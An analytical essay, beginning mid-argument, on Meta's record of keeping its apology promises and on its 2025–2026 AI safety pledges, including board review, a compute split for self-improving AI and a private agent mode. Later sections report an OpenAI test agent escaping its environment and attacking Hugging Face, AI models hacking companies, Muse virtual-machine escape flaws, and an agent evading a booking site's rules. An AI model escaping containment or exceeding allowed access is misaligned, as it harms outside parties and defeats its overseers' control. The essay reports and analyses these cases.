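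The distinction better predicts what Facebook left unchanged. It kept News Feed running for everyone because Zuckerberg never apologised for creating it, and it kept giving apps friends' data after 2011 because neither his essay nor the order called for it to stop. What an apology omits can therefore suggest which practices will continue.

### How much 14 promises can prove

Of the twelve promises with a known outcome, eight were visible, and Facebook kept seven of the twelve. If visibility made no difference, at least six of the seven kept promises would still be visible ones about 15% of the time by chance. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they take a pattern seriously.

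The real uncertainty is larger, because six of the 14 promises came out of a single scandal, when the same managers were working under the same pressure, so they are hardly independent tests. Also, if Facebook kept both of the promises that nobody could check, it would have kept three of the six hidden promises and six of the other eight, which is barely a difference. The main reason to believe the explanation is that it is plausible, since a company has less reason to keep a promise when nobody can tell whether it has.

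### Apologies and trust in experiments

Psychologists and economists have tested how apologies and promises affect trust. They measure whether people trust someone again, not whether they should.

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 200 students played a manager hiring a tax accountant. They watched a videotaped interview in which the recruiter told the candidate that her former employer said she had filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

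An apology generally repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. The researchers' explanation is that people forgive a single poor performance, since able people have bad days, but treat a single dishonest act as proof of bad character, and an apology admits to the act.

A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling on whether she was guilty. Students now trusted her more when her answer matched the ruling. But on most measures, those who learned that she had cheated on purpose and then lied trusted her almost as much as those who had heard her confess. Kim and colleagues call this tendency irrational and warn that it rewards lying.

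Facebook's public statements follow the pattern that worked best in these experiments. Zuckerberg apologised for incompetence, admitting to a "bad job", "poor execution" and too narrow a view. When the FTC alleged deception in 2011, the company "expressly" denied it. This may not have been a strategy, because lawyers have their own reasons for denying allegations. But Zuckerberg described to the public as a mistake the same conduct that the FTC alleged was deceptive, and the students judged the same tax return very differently depending on whether they thought it was a mistake or a lie.

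The experiments also lend some support to Zuckerberg's decision in 2024 to apologise less, at least where critics accuse him of bad faith. Fuoli et al. note that specialists in crisis communication have generally recommended apology as the best way to restore a company's image, but that experiments on trust between individuals do not always support this. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Vows To Stop Apologizing To Bad Faith Politicians* suggests a third course, explaining the trade-offs behind difficult decisions instead of giving way each time.

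Unlike students judging a stranger on video, the 262 players in *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) could lose money by misjudging their partner. Each player got $6 a round and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Passing tripled the money to $18. The partner then appeared to decide how much to give back, but the amounts were fixed in advance at nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Half the players first received messages falsely promising them $12. Before the third round, some got an apology, some a promise to return $9 every time, some both and some neither.

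In the third round, among players who had not heard the lies, the promise raised the share who passed their money by 58 percentage points. The apology raised it by six points, which could easily be chance. By the sixth round, the promise made no clear difference either, because players had seen the partner return the money several times and trusted those actions.

After deception, the promise's immediate effect was 51 points smaller, which left almost none of it. Deception without a later promise or apology would permanently lower the share who passed by an estimated 37 points, though "permanently" is a projection from seven rounds.

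The apology may have failed because it was short and offered no compensation. Unlike the accountant's, it also contained no promise. *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust* (Tomlinson, 2012) used the same kind of game and found that the effects of an apology and a promise depended on each other, so it would be rash to conclude that apologies never help.

Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours the recovery of trust, because every player found out after each round what the partner had returned, or would have returned. Facebook's users, by contrast, could not see whether an app had received their data, so even a completely reformed company would have struggled to win back trust through its actions. The paper also cites earlier work in which binding contracts hindered trust, because people credited the contract for good behaviour. The same reasoning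 applies to Meta's court-ordered limits for teenagers. Obeying them for ten years would reveal little about how the company treats promises nobody can enforce.

*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) is the closest study to Meta's situation because it followed real customers of one company through repeated failures. Three of its four economists worked at Uber at the time. The team randomly assigned 1.5 million riders whose trips had arrived much later than Uber estimated to eight groups. Some riders received no apology, and others received one of three kinds, including one that said Uber was working hard to provide reliable arrival times. Half of the riders who got each kind of apology, and half of those who got none, also received a $5 coupon.

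An apology in words alone had no clear effect on spending in the first week and had slightly reduced spending after 84 days. Apologies with coupons did better, but a coupon with no apology raised spending by about as much in the first week, so the increase was probably due mostly to the coupon.

Some riders had a second and a third late trip, and the economists again chose at random who got another apology. After the second late trip, another apology with a coupon no longer helped. Halperin and colleagues conclude that repeated apologies can make matters worse, particularly when they promise improvement, because customers hold the company to a higher standard and then see it fail again.

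The effects were small, about one or two per cent of spending, and Uber's riders could switch to a competitor far more easily than Facebook's users could. Yet the study matches how critics came to hear Zuckerberg. The New York Review of Books wrote in 2018 that with each apology his blundering seemed "less like naiveté and more like malignant obliviousness". In the terms of the accountant experiment, repetition had turned a question of competence into one of integrity. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi, reviewing this research, report that apologies work less well after failures of integrity, and that they seem more sincere when they mention changes in procedure. A promised fix therefore makes an apology more persuasive before anyone knows whether the company will deliver it.

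### Did the apologies replace reform?

Tufekci argued in 2018 that for 14 years Zuckerberg had made decisions that enriched him and eroded users' privacy, then offered much the same apology. He could not plausibly claim surprise, she wrote, because outsiders kept warning him. Nobody inside the company could overrule him, and its business depended on watching people, so she saw the repeated apologies as a symptom of "a profound crisis of accountability". She proposed an internal ombudsman with real power, proper access for independent researchers and a different business model, which regulation might have to force on the company.

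Her argument is stronger on what Facebook avoided than on what it did. The company delivered most of the small fixes, and she conceded that it had sometimes refrained from bad behaviour. But the changes closest to her remedies, the privacy committee of 2019 and the auditor of 2026, both came from governments. "Replaced" is too strong, because the apologies do not seem to have prevented government action. The FTC continued its first investigation after Zuckerberg's apology in 2010 and opened another within days of the Cambridge Analytica reports. Still, the apologies alone never produced a reform as large as the committee or the auditor.

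Don Graham, the former newspaper publisher who vouched for Zuckerberg in 2018, had some evidence for his view. In Frontline's interview *Donald Graham* (2018), he recalled that in 2005 he and Zuckerberg had nearly agreed verbally that Graham's company would invest in Facebook. A venture-capital firm then offered well over twice as much. Zuckerberg called to say he had "a moral dilemma" because he had told Graham he would like to do business with him. Graham released him and thought the call unusually decent for a 20-year-old.

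Zuckerberg dropped an understanding, though not a firm promise, once it became expensive. He acted honourably by raising the problem with the other party, who released him from it, but Meta cannot telephone billions of users to ask for their agreement.

Graham (2018) disclosed his connection in a newspaper column, *Former Washington Post publisher*, writing "I do not pretend to be unbiased" and citing his six years on Facebook's board. He also argued that Facebook had really changed. He told Frontline that he had seen "dozens of actions" since Cambridge Analytica, but that he knew of them only from what appeared on his own Facebook page. He was judging the company by its visible fixes, which are the ones it usually delivers.

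Facebook kept three of its six promises from 2018 and partly kept two, so the count mostly supports Graham. But the sixth was the audit, and a judge found that Facebook had known from the start that it could not do what it promised. Unless Meta wins its appeal, Graham's prediction that the company would at least "try as hard as it can" was wrong about the audit.

Zuckerberg defended Meta by pointing to its scale. "Solutions take a good amount of time", he told reporters in November 2018, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg responds to criticism after major New York Times story* (2018). This is largely fair for moderation, because people post on Facebook in more than 100 languages and the company can't read everything before it appears.

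Facebook could change quickly, however, when Zuckerberg made something the priority, as an example from Graham shows. Graham said the company sold no mobile advertising when it went public, so Zuckerberg called in his best programmers and told them to create some. Within a year, by Graham's account, mobile advertisements brought in an enormous share of revenue. He meant to show how hard it is to change such a company, but Facebook made this change in less time than it took to deliver the Clear History tool.

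Scale is an even weaker excuse for the audit. No amount of effort in 2018 would have let Facebook trace data that had left its servers years earlier. The company therefore had good reason to tell the public what an investigation could not find, rather than promise a full one.

### Promises that made no news

All these counts start from scandals, which distorts them. Suppose a company makes 200 promises and breaks ten. If newspapers report all ten breaches but only five of the 190 promises it keeps, the company will seem to break two promises in three, when it breaks one in twenty. Some of Graham's "dozens of actions" were presumably kept promises that drew little press coverage.

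For example, on the same call in November 2018, Zuckerberg said Facebook would let users appeal its decisions to an independent body with binding powers. The company created that body, the Oversight Board, but histories of his apologies seldom mention it, because he promised it while defending himself and nothing about it needed an apology. Those histories are incomplete in other ways. The Star's list, which the paper calls "by no means comprehensive", omits his July 2018 apology for suggesting that Holocaust deniers might be making an honest mistake.

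The press also misses breaches that outsiders cannot see. For example, users did not learn for years that some developers could still collect friends' data. A list of scandals therefore omits promises that the company kept or broke without public notice, and outsiders cannot tell which group is larger.

The 14 promises avoid part of this problem because they come from the company's statements at the time, not from later reports of what went wrong. But they exclude anything Zuckerberg promised when he wasn't facing public anger, including the 2014 pledge about friends' data. Calculating a true rate would require a list of every public promise Meta has made and its outcome, and nobody appears to have compiled one.

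## Meta's AI safety pledges of 2025 and 2026 judged against the record

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The company confirmed the document was genuine, said the passages were a mistake, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

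Most of Meta's other AI safety pledges are too new or too vague to check, but it has had more than a year to act on the promises it made after this report. Within about two weeks it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers. It also limited which of its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities, teenagers could use. In October it promised to let parents block one-to-one chats with the characters from early 2026. In January 2026 it announced that it would instead cut off teenagers' access to the characters until a new version with parental controls was ready.

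Meta changed the rules quickly but delayed the controls. The delay probably did little harm, because few parents turn on such controls, while suspending the characters protected every user Meta knew to be a teenager. But Meta acted under pressure. In September 2025 the FTC had begun examining what Meta and six other companies did to protect children from companion chatbots, according to Fortune (2026), and New Mexico's child-safety trial was about to begin. The court's order in that case reportedly bans sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. If the order survives Meta's appeal, a judge can punish the company if such conversations happen again in New Mexico.

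A parent or reporter could check the chatbots' new behaviour by opening a teenager's account and starting a conversation, but nobody outside Meta could check the rules until Reuters obtained them. Several departments had approved one rule that almost any parent would have rejected. That is reason for caution about Meta's main pledge of 2026, which gives its board of directors another set of internal rules to approve.

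### The pledges of 2026

Zuckerberg's broader pledges in 2025 were almost too vague to break. In July he wrote that Meta would have to be "rigorous" in reducing the risks of AI and "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. Open-sourcing a model, in his sense, means publishing it so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which the company linked to safety commitments it had signed in May 2024, is more detailed but covers only catastrophic outcomes. It aims to keep the risk of them within what Meta itself judges to be "tolerable levels".

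He was more specific on 10 August 2026, when he published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. He argued that the main danger is for one company, government or AI to become far more powerful than everyone else. The best protection, he thought, is to give everyone a capable AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. He returned to the subject on 15 September in a post on X. In the essay and the post, he made or implied four pledges about Meta's own conduct:

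- Meta's board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, and will review whether each release meets them.
- Meta will devote the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people, and only the rest to AI that improves itself.
- Meta will build a private mode for its agents in which even Meta cannot see a user's information.
- Meta will use independent evaluators and advisers.

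The last is barely a pledge. Zuckerberg called using independent evaluators the industry's best practice, according to 凤凰网's *扎克伯格发声：AI安全应靠独立评估方，而非放缓发展* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Bloomberg. He evidently meant that Meta follows this practice or should follow it.

Much of the rest of the essay proposes what others should do. He wanted AI companies to give the government early versions of their models during training and to lend it engineers to secure critical systems. He also encouraged other companies to give their boards a similar role. He asked the government to speed up the building of data centres, keep its limits on chip exports, and let companies train models on the output of other models. Casey Newton, who had defended the usefulness of Zuckerberg's apologies in 2024, wrote in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that these policies "map neatly to Meta's commercial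 interests". That is true of most of them, though lending the government engineers would cost Meta something. Meta cannot break a proposal for somebody else, so none of these belongs in a test of whether it keeps its promises.

| Pledge | How specific is it? | Who could detect a breach? | Who could punish it? | What does keeping it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board approves release criteria | It names a body, but not the criteria | Directors and staff | Regulators, if Meta misled the public or investors | A delayed release, if the board ever refuses one |
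| Most computing power serves people | It gives no percentage or definition | Only Meta | Practically nobody | Possibly falling behind rivals |
| A private mode | It says what Meta will be unable to see, and gives a date | Users for the date, security researchers for the rest | The FTC, the states and customers | Data that Meta could have used for training |
| Outside evaluators | It gives no names, scope or date | The evaluators, if they may speak | Practically nobody | Little, unless they can stop a release |

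No regulator's order requires any of the four pledges, but a state could still sue over them. No order required the 2018 app audit either, and New Mexico won a judgment over it, which is now under appeal. To win a similar case over an AI pledge, a state would have to show that Meta's statement was false. It could do that if Meta promised that it could not read a user's data and then read it. If the pledge used a phrase like "significant majority", Meta could argue about what it had meant.

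### A board that Zuckerberg elects

Zuckerberg gave a good reason for involving the board when he wrote that it was in nobody's interest, including his own, for him or anyone else to be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. If the directors can refuse a release, this is the first time he has voluntarily offered to share such an important decision.

It isn't clear that the directors can block a release. He wrote that the board would have the power to approve the criteria, but described its role in individual releases as "reviewing" whether they comply. He did not say what would happen if the directors thought a model failed and he disagreed. He also did not say whether Meta would publish the criteria, which matters because a board could faithfully apply weak criteria and approve every model.

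The pledge also covers only the release of models, but a model can do damage before its release. In the summer of 2026, according to Platformer, an agent that OpenAI was testing internally escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A board that reviewed only releases would not have had to examine that agent. Zuckerberg wrote that "the most dangerous scenario" for the balance of power would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, yet the pledge states no role for the board in that case.

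Zuckerberg's control of Meta weakens both its privacy committee and the board's AI role, but the FTC's 2019 settlement gives the committee much firmer legal protection. Meta cannot abolish the committee on its own, and Zuckerberg can be punished for falsely certifying the privacy programme it oversees. Meta could end the board's AI role at any time, and nobody outside the company would have a right to object.

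On 20 October, ten weeks after the essay, Zuckerberg used his majority of the votes to approve a new class of non-voting Meta shares. Holding companies named after him and his wife, Priscilla Chan, held 56.1% of the voting power, so they could approve the shares by signing a written consent. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) notified the other shareholders that there would be no meeting and that they did not need to do anything.

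Under the plan, which takes effect in January 2027, shareholders will receive one new Class C share for each share they own. Meta can then use Class C shares to pay employees or buy companies without reducing Zuckerberg's voting power. He can also sell his Class C shares without losing votes, within limits set by an agreement with the company. A special committee of independent directors unanimously recommended the plan, and the directors say they secured conditions on his sales that protect other shareholders. But any director who considers refusing a model knows that Zuckerberg can replace her at the next election without any outside shareholder's vote.

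Meta could have shown the new process at work on 8 September, four weeks after the essay, when it launched Muse, a personal agent that runs on what it called its most capable model yet. The announcement listed many protections but did not mention a review by the board (Meta, 2026). By early December there was no public sign of the criteria or of any decision the directors had made under them, though the board may have done its work privately. Outsiders would learn most from a refusal, because approvals alone would not show whether the board was reviewing models carefully, had been lucky or was just doing what Meta wanted.

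### A majority of computing power

The pledge about computing power concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs better versions of itself. Zuckerberg fears that one such system could become more powerful than everyone else combined. But he wrote that any lab that doesn't give such a system substantial computing power "will inherently fall behind". He therefore argued that Meta and others should build enough capacity to stay competitive, while using most of it for people's own goals.

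In September, Zuckerberg said Meta was committing a significant majority of its computing power to serving people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He did not define "serving people", so Meta could count the computers that choose posts for Instagram, or those that train the next version of Muse, since people will eventually use it. Outsiders can estimate how many chips Meta buys, but not how it uses them.

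Even a precise version of the promise might not achieve its purpose. In his essay, Zuckerberg supposes that a self-improving system could get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. If Meta gave that system 10% of its computing power and people the other 90%, the system's 10 units would do the work of 1,000, compared with 90 for people. The system would then have about 92% of Meta's effective capacity, even though Meta had kept its promise. To hold the system below half, Meta would have to give it less than 1% of the computing power.

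Meta could restore the balance by giving people's agents the same improvements as fast as the system improved itself, but Zuckerberg did not promise that. He rightly wrote that people must direct most of the *intelligence*, but he offered them only a share of the computers.

Meta would also have more reason to drop this pledge than any other. Zuckerberg has said that AI is perhaps the most competitive industry in history and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If a rival moved ahead by giving more computing power to self-improvement, Meta could lose its position by keeping the promise, and no outsider could tell if it quietly changed the split. Facebook had a mixed record on promises that hurt its business, but none was both this potentially harmful to the business and this hard to check.

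### A private mode, later this year

When Meta launched Muse, it said the private mode would arrive "later this year" and would encrypt everything on the agent's machine with a key that only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) also reports that Meta was aiming for the end of the year. There was no public sign of the private mode by early December, but Meta still had a few weeks. A delay would not be surprising, since the company once took 20 months to deliver a history tool it had promised within a few months.

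Until then, Meta can use what people ask its models unless they opt out, as they had to with News Feed and Beacon. Muse will probably also hold far more sensitive material than a list of purchases, because people connect it to their email, calendars and payment accounts.

Meta has learned something since 2006, though, and Muse launched with controls that are considerably better than Beacon's vanishing box. A separate program, Sentinel, allows or blocks each action and prompts the user about sensitive ones, such as sending an email or buying something. Users can see a record of everything the agent has done and choose whether it may only read their mail or also send it. Executives told Axios they knew that people who must approve every small action start approving without thinking.

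Zuckerberg compared the private mode to WhatsApp, but an agent is harder to make private than a messaging service. WhatsApp encrypts a message on the sender's phone and decrypts it on the recipient's, so Meta's servers relay the message without being able to read it. Muse has to read an email before answering it, and it does this on a computer in Meta's data centre. Meta therefore has to block its own access to the data while its computer processes it. Researchers could check much of this protection if Meta published the software and let them confirm that its servers ran it.

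The private mode is still the best of the four pledges. It is specific, has a date, and would deprive Meta of data it could otherwise use to train models. The FTC's order also forbids Meta to misrepresent how private its products are, so a false claim could lead to a large fine. The order should also cover Meta's promise that Muse does not share conversations with the company's advertising systems, but only someone inside Meta could easily check whether that remained true.

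### Evaluators without a veto

Outside evaluators could examine some of what the public cannot see, but how much they help depends on their access. The assessors under the FTC's first order relied heavily on Facebook's managers, while the auditor in the 2026 settlement can inspect raw data. Zuckerberg did not say how much access evaluators would have, or whether they could publish a finding that Meta disliked.

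In June 2026, the Trump administration was pressing Meta, the only major American developer that had not agreed, to submit its AI for federal review, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites *The New York Times*. Seven weeks later, Zuckerberg proposed that labs give the government models that were still in training. He may have changed his mind, or he may have preferred an informal partnership to a review that could delay a release. He wrote that he opposed "a rigid process and review timeline", which suggests the second.

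### Competition, liability and the delay to Muse

Zuckerberg wrote his September post days after Dario Amodei, the head of the rival developer Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown among AI companies. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI had supported the proposal. Zuckerberg replied that each company already has enough reason to be careful. People "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he wrote, so companies that want customers have to make their agents do what people ask. He also wrote that companies face "significant liability" for harm, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports.

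The first half of this argument holds for faults that customers notice. If Muse books the wrong flight or deletes a user's files, the user will complain and may leave. Beacon is a good precedent, because customers disliked it, Overstock suspended its use of it, and it never recovered commercially.

Competition does much less to protect people who are not the customer. If an agent evades a booking site's rules to get its owner a table at a full restaurant, it helps the owner but harms the restaurant and the other diners. The booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios. Companies competing for customers may even favour the agent most willing to cheat on a customer's behalf. Customers also can't punish faults they never see, and for years Facebook users did not know which apps could read their data.

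Liability can protect outsiders, and Meta's history offers some support for this. The company accepted strict limits on teenagers' use of its apps after dozens of states sued. But by then the states had been in court for almost three years, and New Mexico won its privacy judgment eight years after Meta made the promises at issue. Liability works best when harm is common, someone can trace it, and the company survives to pay.

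The threat of lawsuits works badly for disasters. If releasing a model carried a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $10 billion. But Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion in August 2026, and shareholders cannot lose more than the whole company, so their expected loss would be about $1.5 billion. The threat of lawsuits would make them weigh about 15% of the risk they were imposing on everyone else.

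Zuckerberg's essay also undermines his claim that companies can take their time. If a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, a company that waits two months for safety reasons gives up that advantage. This is why Amodei wanted companies to slow down together. Zuckerberg answered that Meta had already slowed down by itself, delaying Muse for several months to make it safe and secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote.

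If that is right, it is good evidence for him, because Meta gave up months in a race where he thinks months matter. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts* partly supports him, describing an extensive effort to make the agent safe before release.

Meta seems to have been less patient in the last weeks before the launch. Each person's Muse runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers found several flaws that could let an agent escape from its virtual machine. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive databases inside Meta. The matter reached Zuckerberg, and security teams worked nights and weekends on it.

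The company began this push on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch. Ten days after the launch, executives wrote in an internal post that the work had lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after the public started using Muse. An anonymous Meta employee told Koebler that the company wanted fixes that would not delay the launch. The employee called the results "half-baked protections" and said that many senior engineers expected a massive data breach.

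Koebler notes that such a rush is not unusual before a big launch, and at least one of the flaws was related to a bug in widely used Linux software that came to light only in July. Meta found these problems before the launch, and it offers $300,000 to anyone who reports a new way for an agent to escape. Still, outside researchers have found other security problems in Muse since September.

Zuckerberg and the employee could both be telling the truth. Meta may have held Muse back for months and then refused to hold it back any longer. In that case, the delay shows Meta will wait for safety up to a point, and the late rush suggests it had reached that point by the end of August. A coordinated slowdown would matter most in this situation, when a company knows about a problem and worries about what its rivals will do in the meantime.

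### Three replies

Roy Austin was Meta's vice president of civil rights until he left in March 2025. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (Austin, 2026), he called Zuckerberg's essay optimistic and empowering at first glance, then asked which Zuckerberg had written it. He contrasted the Zuckerberg who had paid for whole teams to work on responsible technology with the one who demanded in 2023 that every group outside engineering become "leaner". Austin suggests that most of those teams are no longer at Meta. He expected the company to reply that other employees now do the work, but because he had left, he could not say how many do.

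Two of his other points can be checked without inside knowledge. Meta is spending tens of millions of dollars against political candidates who want to regulate AI, which is at odds with an essay about checks and balances. Meta also left RE100, a group of companies that commit to renewable energy, because it was using so much natural gas, weeks before Zuckerberg promised that it would build its data centres responsibly. Its exit from RE100 is a recent example of Meta abandoning a voluntary commitment once its AI plans made it hard to keep.

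Austin also questioned what Zuckerberg means by alignment. Most AI companies use the word to mean making a model behave safely and follow the values they have chosen. Zuckerberg wants agents to share each user's "goals and values, not our company's". Austin asked what happens if a user values bullying, or wants help oppressing other people. Zuckerberg did allow for "important legal and safety boundaries" on what Muse would help with, but Meta has to decide where those boundaries lie, and he wrote almost nothing about that in the essay.

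Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety charity, thinks Zuckerberg is planning for the wrong problem. He pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions, and asked what made Meta think that it or anyone else "could control something exponentially smarter" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Spreading agents widely protects well against a tyrant only if people can control their agents.

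Zuckerberg answers that billions of people will not adopt agents they don't trust, so companies must have solved alignment by the time everyone has one. He infers too much from popularity. Billions of people used Facebook while it was misleading them about who could see their data. An agent could also serve people well in everyday tasks and still behave dangerously in rare situations. Aguirre's remedy, a government pause on advanced AI, goes much further than the hacks alone can justify. The hacks are strong evidence that companies cannot yet reliably contain their own models, but they are a weaker guide to how long companies will take to learn.

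Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote the reply that bears most directly on Zuckerberg's record. He objected that the essay treats safety as a question of who has the technology, instead of whether anyone can control it. He also found no explanation of how the plan would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg wrote that biological attacks have been rare even though the means have existed for decades, and that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Facebook handled News Feed and Beacon the same way. That approach is reasonable for a website, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone adjusted the strategy.

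Newton also noted that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to develop a way to slow the technology down. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was one of them. Her signature shows that even one of Zuckerberg's senior researchers doubts that companies will be careful enough by themselves, though it doesn't prove that he is wrong about competition.

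Some critics agree with part of the essay. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right that open-source AI is important, because people will need it to defend themselves against hacking. But he said only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems of its design, even fully open-source ones, and he hoped for as much competition as possible.

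### Where the comparison with social media fails

Critics compare Meta's AI plans with its social networks because Mark Zuckerberg runs both and makes similar promises about empowering people. The comparison is in some ways too harsh on Meta.

Unlike Facebook, Muse carries no advertisements. Most people will use it free, and others will pay $20 or $100 a month. Meta loses subscription revenue if users stop trusting Muse and cancel, so privacy and revenue conflict less than they do at Facebook. That could change, because Meta told Axios it was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. If Meta earned a commission on purchases made through Muse, it would have an incentive to recommend products that don't suit the user.

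Users can also leave Muse more easily than Facebook. Someone who switches to a rival's agent loses what Muse has stored about her, but she does not need her friends to switch too, as she would if she left Facebook. Zuckerberg's argument about competition is therefore stronger for agents than it was for Facebook.

Only users and a few journalists could hold Facebook to its word in 2006, but AI companies now face scrutiny from governments, professional evaluators, rival researchers and their own staff. Anyone can test a model that Meta open-sources, whereas nobody outside the company could inspect Facebook's servers. In August, Zuckerberg promised to resume releasing such models soon, and Meta announced one, Muse Glimmer, the same day. It also said it would publish a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*.

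But the comparison is too easy on Meta in other ways, most clearly for open models. Facebook could add controls to News Feed in three days and shut Beacon down, but Meta cannot recall a model that people have copied onto their own computers. If Muse Glimmer or a successor turned out to help criminals, Meta could apologise and withdraw it from its website, but the criminals would keep their copies. Nearly all safety work on open models therefore has to happen before release, and a promise to fix problems later offers very little protection.

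Keeping an AI safety pledge also involves a technical problem that Facebook's earlier privacy promises did not. In 2013 Facebook knew exactly how to stop apps from collecting friends' data, but it took two years to cut most of them off. The record of those years is mainly evidence of how willing the company was to do things it knew how to do. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system much more capable than its makers will do what they want, so Zuckerberg could make a sincere AI safety pledge, fund the work fully, and still fail to keep it.

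The closest precedent for that is the app audit of 2018, when Facebook promised to trace data that it had no way to trace. An honest AI pledge would therefore include what the company does not know how to do, and what it will do if it cannot find out in time. None of the four pledges Zuckerberg made in 2026 includes the second part. Other developers have gone somewhat further, at least on paper. OpenAI has published a framework for increasingly dangerous capabilities. Platformer reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on a new model in August 2026 after concluding that the model might have reached the framework's "critical" level for hacking. Outsiders could see which rule OpenAI was applying and what it did as a result. Meta has a framework too, but when it delayed Muse, it did not tell the public which test Muse had failed or what had changed by the time it passed.
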